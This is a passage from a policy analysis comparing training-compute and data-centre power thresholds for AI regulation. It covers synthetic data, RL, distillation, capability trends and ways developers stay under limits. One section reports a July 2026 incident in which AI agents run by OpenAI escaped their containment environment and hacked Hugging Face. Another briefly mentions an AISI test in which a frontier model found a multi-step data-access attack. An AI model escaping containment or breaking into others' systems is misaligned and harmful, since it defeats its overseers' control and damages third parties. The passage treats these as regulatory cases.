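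Training FLOP is harder to defend as a unit for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about half the EU's threshold, and scores it 139.6 on an index that combines many tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from a year earlier, took nearly eight times as much training and scores 127.7. A rule based on that threshold alone would therefore cover Llama but miss gpt-oss-120b, despite its higher score. Training FLOP is easier to defend within one generation, since gpt-oss-120b outscored the smaller gpt-oss model, trained with a ninth of the FLOP, at every token budget that Ruiloba Portilla compared.

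A second defence of thresholds relies on the cost of inference. Ord accepts part of it, since a thief who steals a model still has to pay to run it, and running it at the scale of a commercial service would cost far more than training it. But he makes an exception for someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as obtaining information for a chemical or biological weapon.

Current prices make that exception a large one. NVIDIA says its GB200 racks can run gpt-oss-120b for two cents per million tokens. At that price, 50 million tokens cost a dollar and a billion cost $20. This is a manufacturer's figure for its own equipment, but even at fifty times the price, a billion tokens would cost $1,000. Stronger models are more expensive but still affordable. In one of AISI's experiments, a frontier model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data,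 using less than £150 in tokens. The whole project cost under £1,000. Ruiloba Portilla himself estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 with an outlier excluded. If the same rates applied to AISI's attack, the £150 job would cost between £2 and £6 a year later.

Cost still limits anyone who wants to run millions of agents, and those users would need a large site that a power threshold could catch. But a small group with an open-weight model needs very little power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a service running Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch's index, on NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. One GB200 rack draws about 174 kW with cooling, about a third of the power at which the EU's reporting duty for data centres begins. At the cautious estimate of 5 joules per token,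 it could write 3 billion tokens a day, enough for one of AISI's week-long tasks. The developer's FLOP total would be the same whether one rack or a thousand ran the model.

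## Do synthetic data, reinforcement learning and distillation count?

Most legal thresholds leave out ordinary use of a finished model, but much of the computing before release is harder to classify. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most published estimates include only the final pretraining run. This omission mattered little when the EU was drafting its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers now use more compute in other stages, and lawmakers differ on which of them to count.

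### Where the computing goes

A developer building a new model typically does five kinds of work, though the order varies:

1. Experiments. Researchers test ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at larger scale and abandon many runs along the way.
2. Synthetic data. An existing model writes text, problems or worked solutions, and software filters out the poor ones. For Kimi K2, models wrote whole practice environments, including the tasks, the tools and the scoring rules.
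3. Pretraining, on a mixture of human and synthetic text.
4. RL. Software or a separate "reward model" scores the model's attempts at tasks.
5. Distillation. A smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

Final training runs account for a small part of developers' spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put them at 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Chips do less arithmetic per hour during experiments, which involve more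 waiting and more failed jobs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

Researchers can estimate the FLOP behind some experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the FLOP used to develop each one. Among those that needed significant resources, the FLOP required doubled every year. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year over much of the same period.

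The share of compute used to generate synthetic data varies widely. For Microsoft's phi-4, it was about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, though Epoch AI considers that share an extreme case.

Fine-tuning and RL once added almost nothing to training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on example answers took about 1% as many FLOP as pretraining it. For OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, Epoch AI's best guess is less than 10%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was about 20%. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, RL would use more compute than pretraining within a year, and after that it could grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips. Leading developers rarely publish a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the compute now goes to RL.

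Outsiders might learn more from proposals like Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how the company divides its compute and includes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor those figures. Anthropic chose compute partly because the company considers it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

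RL's FLOP total also depends on whether it includes generating the model's attempts. Generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter and training on it takes six, so generation makes up a quarter of RL's FLOP if the developer trains once on every attempt. If only one attempt in ten is useful, the model generates ten tokens for each one it learns from, and generation makes up 77% (20 FLOP out of 26). The share was even higher for AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning step would miss 99.8% of the total.

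### What the rules count

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act describes training compute as the computation used to improve a model before deployment, through activities such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission decided it couldn't list every such activity, so under its guidelines developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if they discard most of the data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

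California's SB 53 has a shorter definition. A developer adds up the computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications it makes to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention failed experiments or synthetic data, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that the law doesn't address distillation either.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes the broadest proposal. It would count everything a developer spends to produce the finished system, because a developer could otherwise move work into whichever step the rules ignore. The exceptions are free resources already open to everyone and work that only reduces risks to society. Its other principles would allow reasonable estimates, require an itemised report that an auditor could check, set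 separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update everything regularly.

| Computing | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| RL | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, with rejected samples | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | Exempt | Not mentioned | Exempt, but regulators may count a developer's own recent releases |
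| Failed experiments | Exempt | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training a reward model | Exempt | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Exempt | Not mentioned | Counts if the developer trained it |
| Safety testing | Exempt | Not mentioned | Exempt if it only reduces risk |

Experts disagree most about synthetic data. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving it out of the compute count, although they acknowledged that recital 111 names it. They would count a computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. This would include RL attempts, which are useful mainly to the model that made them, but not a set of synthetic mathematics problems, which any developer could train on. They also doubted that anyone could calculate the compute used to make synthetic data. One popular dataset came from 17 models,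 many of them closed systems whose owners don't disclose their compute.

The Commission's approach fits the recital better and leaves a smaller gap, but depends on good records. It also avoids an awkward boundary in SB 53. Suppose a model writes a million solutions, software keeps the correct ones, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. The developer could classify the compute used to write the solutions as part of reinforcement learning, which counts under SB 53, or as data preparation, which probably doesn't. Under the EU guidelines, that compute counts either way.

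There is a smaller dispute over whether safety work should count. Erben and colleagues would count safety training because it often makes a model more capable as well, and regulators would struggle to separate the two effects. Casper and colleagues accept that the distinction is unclear and would make developers justify each exemption in writing. The Commission exempts purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, which is easier to identify.

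Erben and colleagues would also spare developers detailed tracking of small items that together take less than 20% of training compute. Llama 3.1's fine-tuning took far less than that, but DeepSeek-R1's post-training took almost exactly 20%. An allowance designed for minor techniques would soon have covered a stage that produces much of a reasoning model's skill.

### One model, two totals

In this hypothetical pipeline, with illustrative numbers, a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on data from its own teacher model, which has a trillion.

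| Step | FLOP | EU count | SB 53 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 3 × 10²⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| Training the teacher | 7 × 10²⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher writes 2 trillion tokens; developer keeps a quarter | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0 |
| Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| RL: 4 trillion tokens of attempts, half used for training | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
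| Total | 1.12 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ |

The model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below California's 10²⁶. The thresholds are far enough apart that this could happen with identical counting rules, but the rules matter here too, because the model's total under SB 53 would also be below the EU's threshold. If Congress adopted the 10²⁵ threshold that Anthropic has proposed but kept SB 53's way of counting, this model would fall below it.

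The European result depends on small details. If the Commission let developers ignore rejected samples, the data would add only 10²⁴ FLOP and the total would be 9 × 10²⁴, under the threshold. The total would also fall below the threshold, to 8 × 10²⁴, if the developer in the example put its synthetic data on the internet. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other text online, and the exemption also covers data the developer published itself. Casper and colleagues anticipated this, and suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released within, for example, six months before the project began.

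Casper and colleagues count 1.12 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole project, which is 14 times the SB 53 total and enough to cross California's threshold. Their figure includes experiments that may have helped several other models, and they admit that assigning basic research to a single model will always be somewhat arbitrary.

The same gap could matter for models near California's threshold. If every figure in the table were ten times larger, the SB 53 total would be 8 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, and the EU total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. Some real models are in that range. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a later clarification that this includes post-training and RL, but the clarification as relayed doesn't mention synthetic data. That omission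 wouldn't matter for a model well below 10²⁶, but for one close to it, a regulator would need to know whether synthetic data was counted.

### What the site's power includes

A site's electricity use includes experiments, failed runs, reward models and every rejected sample, without anyone having to define training. If the developer in the example did all its work at the 100 MW H100 site, at 35% utilisation, the project would take about 57 days. Work that counts under SB 53 would take four of those days, and work that counts in the EU would take six.

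Measuring power also gives RL more weight than counting FLOP does. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% utilisation in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, because RL consists largely of inference. At 10% utilisation, the RL in the example would take 3.6 days instead of one, while pretraining would take three. RL would then be a quarter of the FLOP in the SB 53 count but more than half of the running time. The chips would draw somewhat less power while they waited, but far from enough to cancel the difference. Whether the extra weight helps depends on what the regulator wants to know. The time chips spend waiting for data doesn't make a model more capable, but a developer that gives RL half of its chip time has clearly made RL a priority.

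All of this holds only for work done at the site. If the developer trained its teacher, ran its experiments and generated its data elsewhere, the meter would register only four to seven days of work for the same finished model. Many developers spread their computing across sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the computing a developer uses from what it owns, because some of the largest developers mainly rent from other companies. A regulator would have to combine readings from several providers, each with other customers, to reconstruct one project.

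A developer that buys a finished synthetic dataset from another firm uses only enough power to download and store it. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the synthetic data for phi-4, so the electricity for that work appeared on the meters of whichever data centres were running GPT-4o. In the invented pipeline, buying the synthetic data would remove about two days of load from the site.

A FLOP rule can handle purchased synthetic data better than a power rule, at least in principle. The EU requirement to count private synthetic data isn't limited to data the developer generated, so a buyer would have to ask the seller how much computing it took to generate the data, or estimate it. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating it from the price. Their separate cost threshold would also cover purchases of human-written data, which can be very expensive but takes almost no FLOP or electricity to produce.

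### The teacher's share

Distillation is the hardest case for both units because most of the computing behind a student model's abilities may have happened long before, in another company's facility. Some students learn from text the teacher model has written, so this kind of distillation is a form of synthetic data. Others learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry much more information per word. DistilBERT, an early example of the second method, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta distilled its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

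Denain and Wu mention a case between rival companies. Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Suppose, for illustration, that each exchange contained 2,000 tokens and came from a model with a trillion active parameters.

1. The exchanges total 26 billion tokens.
2. At 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, writing them took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or half a percent of the EU's threshold.
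3. At 5 joules per token, it used about 36 MWh, which is 22 minutes of a 100 MW site's load.

MiniMax would have to add the 5 × 10²² FLOP to its total under the EU guidelines. The addition would hardly change the result, because it leaves out the far larger amount of computing used to train Claude. The 36 MWh would be on the meters of Anthropic's data centres, mixed in with the electricity for ordinary customers.

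Casper and colleagues use the term "distillation loophole" for leaving a teacher model's training compute out of the student's total. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its widely quoted $6 million training budget left out the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues approved of an early draft of the Commission's guidelines because it counted teacher models. The final version exempts the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to produce the student's training data.

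One good argument for the exemption is that a teacher can have dozens of students, and counting its full training compute for each would put even a small model that runs on a phone above the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that nobody knows how to convert the improvement a teacher brings into FLOP. Oddly, though, the guidelines count an old model's training compute in full if a developer builds a new model from its parameters, but not at all if the developer trains new parameters on its answers, even if the two resulting models behave almost identically.

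Casper and colleagues' principles wouldn't close the loophole completely either, because they would count only what the developer itself incurs, including through purchases and formal partnerships. A developer that trained its own teacher, as in the invented pipeline, would have to count that training, but one that paid for access to a competitor's model would count its queries and not the competitor's years of training.

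The first version of New York's RAISE Act, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, covered any model distilled from a covered model, whatever its own FLOP total, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A similar bill in Arizona also covers distilled models. This approach avoids dividing up the teacher's compute. New York's cost minimum would have excluded tiny students, but also capable ones trained for less than $5 million. New York dropped the provision in its March 2026 amendments.

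Enforcing it would have required regulators to prove where a student model's training data came from. Denain and Wu note that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Z.ai may have trained it on Claude's answers, but Denain and Wu put little weight on this evidence because the model could have learned to do this from AI-written text on the public web.

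## How well does each unit track dangerous capability?

Even an accurate count of training FLOP helps a safety regulator only if models with higher counts tend to be more dangerous. Supporters of compute thresholds believe they do, but they rely on a weaker link than critics often assume.

In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim of GovAI describes a training compute threshold as a trigger for further evaluation and argues that a model's FLOP total alone should not determine which rules apply to it. On this view, the total only has to identify models worth testing, and the tests measure the risk.

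The case for training FLOP is based on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and its abilities. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it behaves unexpectedly, and more people are likely to use and depend on it. A developer also knows approximately how much compute a model will need before training begins, so a regulator can require precautions, such as stronger security against theft, before the model exists.

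Cost rises in proportion to total training FLOP, which keeps small developers below the threshold. Heim assumes an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which he calls optimistic. At 35% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million chip-hours and costs $144 million, while 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. Neither figure includes staff or experiments.

Heim calls the link between compute and risk perhaps the most controversial part of his case. If the link is loose, some harmless models will cross the threshold and some dangerous ones will stay under it. The second error is worse, because nobody has to test the dangerous models, while the first only leads to unnecessary testing. A filter can therefore still be useful with many false positives, but false negatives defeat its purpose.

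### What more FLOP buys

Checking the link requires a common scale for models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Their software gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and chooses the numbers that best fit this formula:

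score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the benchmark's slope is 2, a model should score 73% when its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is half a unit below. The fit doesn't use dates or training compute, so any relationship between capability and FLOP comes from the data.

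GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Ho and colleagues also relate the scale to the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Their formula gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. It predicts other models' task lengths fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

Among models that one developer trained with similar methods, each tenfold increase in training FLOP adds about the same amount of capability. That supports the first step of Heim's argument. But Ho and colleagues also estimate that the FLOP needed to reach any fixed capability falls about sixfold a year as methods improve. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later, and with less than 3 × 10²⁴ after two years. Training compute for leading models has grown four-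 to fivefold a year, so on these figures better methods have contributed somewhat more to capability than extra FLOP.

The sixfold estimate is rough, because much of the FLOP data is itself estimated. The scale also reduces every ability to one number. Several Claude models do better on a software benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on a test that uses images, while some Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues describe their efficiency estimate as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. One widely used earlier estimate, which covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, was about threefold a year.

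Training efficiency may improve even faster for models that are catching up. A developer trying to reach last year's best score knows that the score is achievable, can often read how others did it, and can train on the leader's outputs without counting the leader's FLOP. One measure of this catch-up effect uses the smallest training run that had reached each level on an index of test scores by each date. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the FLOP needed to reach a typical level fell 16-fold a year, while a weighted average across levels gives 57-fold.

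Those results are fragile. The rates for individual levels run from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, because only a handful of models define each level. Critics add that developers tune newer models to the tests and that test questions leak into training data. Newer reasoning models also get part of their score from extra computation at run time, which the training total leaves out. Removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which were thought to be inefficient and to make later models look good by comparison, lowers the weighted average only to 44-fold and leaves the typical figure at 16. Some critics of the method still accept that threefold is too low for models that are catching up.

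The choice between these rates determines how long an ability stays above a given threshold.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP buys what 10²⁶ bought |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 57-fold | 7 months |

A follower's model that falls below the threshold is less alarming if testers have already examined the same abilities in the leader's model and found them harmless. If they found a serious danger, the threshold fails badly by exempting a cheap copy from testing, particularly when the copy's developer releases the parameters.

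Reasoning models also weaken the link between training compute and capability, because a large training run is no longer enough to put a model ahead. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model, but Ho and colleagues put its capability at 2.09, below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released five months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on Epoch's capability index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. The timing suggests that this shift caused the acceleration but doesn't prove it.

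General capability is also not the same as dangerous capability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well AI agents will perform, some based on training compute and some on release date. Its forecasts for tests of software work, cybersecurity and AI research use release date to predict how highly people will rate a model's answers, then use that rating to predict the test score. Release date reflects both bigger training runs and better methods, while a FLOP total reflects only the size of the run. However, release date would not work as a legal threshold, because every new model would eventually cross it.

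### Claude models below 10²⁶

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Many of these models took considerably less, and some had advanced the frontier. The article was mainly about a different measure, how well a model predicts text after pretraining, which some developers want to use as a basis for limits.

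According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post the same day that compute follows the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He therefore thinks rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

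Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it had been arguing for a 10²⁵ threshold since June, but the direction of any bias isn't obvious. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company can't see its competitors' totals, but it believes it trains more efficiently than they do, which would leave more of its models between the two thresholds. McCandlish also acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

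The disclosure is much less precise than a regulator would need. Anthropic gave a ceiling for "most" models, so outsiders had to guess which models were above it. On LessWrong, an online forum, the user Vladimir_Nesov wrote that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He thought the mid-sized Opus models, versions 4.5 to 4.8, had probably used less. He had previously estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that generation, counting operations on 8-bit numbers. If his new guess is right, a well-informed outsider had overestimated by a factor of at least three.

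The statement covers only models that Anthropic had released. Kaplan's charts also included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model's FLOP total could be above or below the threshold.

Because of these gaps, the disclosure is compatible with David Sacks's claim, reported by EconoTimes, that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP. He may be right about the very largest models, including some from other companies. But a regulator who took 10²⁷ as typical of the frontier would have overestimated the training compute of several frontier Claude models by more than a factor of ten. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that when California passed SB 53 in 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models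 exceeded its threshold. Those analysts could reasonably have assumed that the few included nearly every frontier model.

backslashN saw bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a developer might reach dangerous capabilities on clusters too small to attract attention. Vladimir_Nesov answered that this depends on how many FLOP the most dangerous abilities need. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient. A developer with the new methods would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to reproduce Fable 5, and more to match a later version. Both numbers are his guesses. The reply does, however, identify the quantity that matters for a threshold, which is the fewest FLOP that would produce a dangerous model with current methods.

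### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident outside the rules. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their containment environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53.

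If McCandlish's explanation is right, the incident is close to the worst kind of false negative. An OpenAI model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would have broken into another company's systems, which is one of the dangers lawmakers had in mind when they wrote these laws.

The public record doesn't settle whether FLOP was the reason California did not treat the incident as reportable. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's position was that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That could refer to the size of the model or to the seriousness of the harm, because the law makes several kinds of incident reportable only if they cause death or injury. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the same incident was reportable in Europe, but warned that future ones may not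 be. Comparing the two laws doesn't settle the question either, because Europe has both a lower FLOP threshold and a different definition of a serious incident.

California's proposed response would help in both cases because its baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, so regulators wouldn't first have to pick out the right models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations, which would also widen incident reporting.

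### False positives under a FLOP rule

A fixed FLOP threshold can also cover too many models, and this problem is growing. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those would be well behind the frontier when released. The Center calls the resulting paperwork a "compliance tax" and argues that rules meant for exceptional cases lose their focus when they cover hundreds of models.

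Heim's argument still partly holds when a FLOP threshold covers a harmless model, because the model would pass its tests and its developer could then have lighter duties. Europe's rebuttable presumption works roughly that way. California's law has no equivalent step, so a large company with an outdated 10²⁶ FLOP model would have the full set of duties.

Besides distillation, the Center lists quantisation (storing a model's parameters less precisely) and pruning (deleting the least useful ones) as ways to derive a small model from a large one. Both use very few FLOP and preserve most of the original model's behaviour, so they raise the same question of whether to count the original's training.

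### What a site's power corresponds to

A site's power capacity is not similarly tied to any one model. If the chips at Amazon's New Carlisle site were equivalent to 818,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, the site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. In a year, it could train almost ninety models with that much compute each, one model with ninety times as much, or none, and its power capacity would be the same in each case.

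The mismatch is just as large at small sites. The next table shows the power a site needs to reach various training FLOP totals in 120 days, the long end of the usual range for large runs, assuming the same PUE and utilisation as the earlier worked example.

| Training total | H100 site | Vera Rubin site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Sacks's figure for leading models) | 425 MW | 175 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | 43 MW | 18 MW |
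| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 16 MW | 7 MW |
| 4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP (gpt-oss-120b) | 2.1 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 10²³ FLOP (biological models, Biden's order) | 0.04 MW | 0.02 MW |

A 100 MW threshold would cover sites that could train the largest models, but a developer could train every model in the table's lower four rows at a smaller site. Meta's actual run for Llama 3.1 finished faster than the table assumes, but its chips would still need only about 25 MW at their rated power, including cooling. Since several frontier Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a site of about 40 MW could probably have trained some of the most capable models of 2026.

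Lowering the power threshold to include an 18 MW Rubin site would produce many false positives, because the average American data centre is 23 MW.

Sites that only serve customers are the largest group of false positives among true AI data centres. Oviedo and colleagues' estimate of 0.7 GWh for a billion ordinary answers implies that ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries would need about 73 MW if none involved long reasoning. A site doing only that work would nearly reach the 75 MW threshold in Texas's grid rules without training a model. If a FLOP rule already covered the model's developer, duties on the site would repeat much of the same work. The site would be a more sensible target for a rule about who may run large numbers of agents, a danger that training FLOP can't indicate.

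Both units miss dangerous narrow biological models unless the rule makes special provision for them. A model that designs proteins or predicts how a virus will mutate can be dangerous even if it can't hold a conversation, and it needs far less compute than a general model. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models. Heim noted in April 2024 that one known model appeared to have crossed it, when none had publicly crossed the general threshold of 10²⁶. A power rule can't make a similar exception, because about 28 H100s, fewer than four full servers, could reach 10²³ FLOP in 120 days, and their power use doesn't reveal whether they are training on genomes or web pages.

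### Power as a guide to a company's research

Facility power is arguably better at tracking how fast a company can improve its models. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Spending on chips and electricity use are both roughly proportional to the hours the chips run. A developer that divided its spending the same way and trained one 10²⁶ FLOP model a year would therefore use about ten times as much electricity as the final run alone. On H100s, that is a steady load of around 140 MW all year, compared with 43 MW for 120 days for the final run.

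The difference between 140 MW and 43 MW is roughly the difference between discovering how to train an efficient model and using methods someone else discovered. A company that discovers the methods itself would probably need large sites for its experiments, so a power threshold might cover it even if each of its models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP. A follower that learned the methods from published papers, departing staff or another model's outputs could skip most of those experiments. A FLOP threshold can therefore miss efficient leaders, while a power threshold is more likely to miss followers.

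McCandlish's forecast strengthens this argument for power. If agents do more of the research on algorithms, they will use chips to run themselves and their experiments, and most of that computing won't count toward a model's training total. It will show up as electricity use, although a meter can't distinguish an agent looking for a better training method from one answering a customer's email. Besides its breakdown of compute, Anthropic proposes measuring the share of AI research that AI performs, which would help with this.

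For this purpose, however, a regulator would need a power figure for the whole company, but a meter covers only one site. Australia's proposal to add up an operator's sites comes closest to a company-wide figure, but data centre operators are often landlords or cloud providers that train no frontier models of their own.

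## How easily can a developer stay under each limit?

A developer can stay under a limit through business decisions it might make anyway, such as adopting a training method that needs less compute or renting space in a second building. It can also conceal what it is doing, for example by hiding a site or reporting a false total. Lawmakers can respond to the business decisions by drafting the rule differently, but no one can act on concealment until it is found.

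### Efficient methods and favourable accounting

Every developer wants to train with fewer FLOP, regardless of the law. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to stay under California's threshold when it trained the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan reported as taking no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer that needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for some level of capability today will need only 10²⁶ in less than five months. By waiting, the developer loses some time but pays for fewer chips, and it breaks no rule that an inspector could enforce.

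Accounting choices help a developer less than better training methods do. In the invented pipeline from the section on synthetic data, publishing the data cut the model's EU total by a third, which is enough for a model just above the threshold but not for one at three times that level. The European Commission could also close such a gap by revising its guidelines, but revisions would not stop training methods from improving.

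Reporting a false FLOP total is concealment, and regulators have few ways to catch it. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU's law, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary scheme all rely on developers' own figures, without an independent technical check. Chips that counted their own operations could provide that check. Ansari says this technology is still at the research stage and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

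### A longer run, or another country

If a law applied to any site with sustained power above 100 MW, a developer could build a slightly smaller site and train there for longer. Training time for leading language models has already grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. The formula Parshall uses for the longest worthwhile run gives a stricter limit of about four and a half months at today's rates of progress. The next table shows how much training a site just under 100 MW could do in each period, using the assumptions from the earlier worked example.

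| Chips at the site | 4.5 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Vera Rubin | 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

A patient developer could use the newer chips to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure EconoTimes gives for leading models, at a site the law didn't cover. The delay would hurt a company whose rivals release new models every few months, but not one that had already planned a long run.

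A site limit also applies only inside the country that sets it. Most data centres are outside Europe, so a European power limit would not cover them. The EU's duties for models apply to any model placed on the European market, wherever the developer trained it. A developer could therefore escape the EU's FLOP threshold by training abroad only if it gave up its European customers.

### One training run at several sites

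Dividing a run among several sites is the most important way around a site limit because large developers already do it for other reasons. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in several data centres, according to its technical report, *Gemini* (2023). *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google trained a later family of models on groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre.

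Google used data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. The groups then combine their results and update every copy identically, so together they train a single model.

How far apart the buildings are affects whether they count as separate sites. The buildings used to train Gemini 2.5 were close together, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. They might count as one data centre under the 10 km rule in Epoch AI's database, but as several under a law that applied to each building separately. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was also trained in more than one data centre, but the distance between them isn't public, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The same paper gives xAI's Grok 3 as an example of a large model trained in one place.

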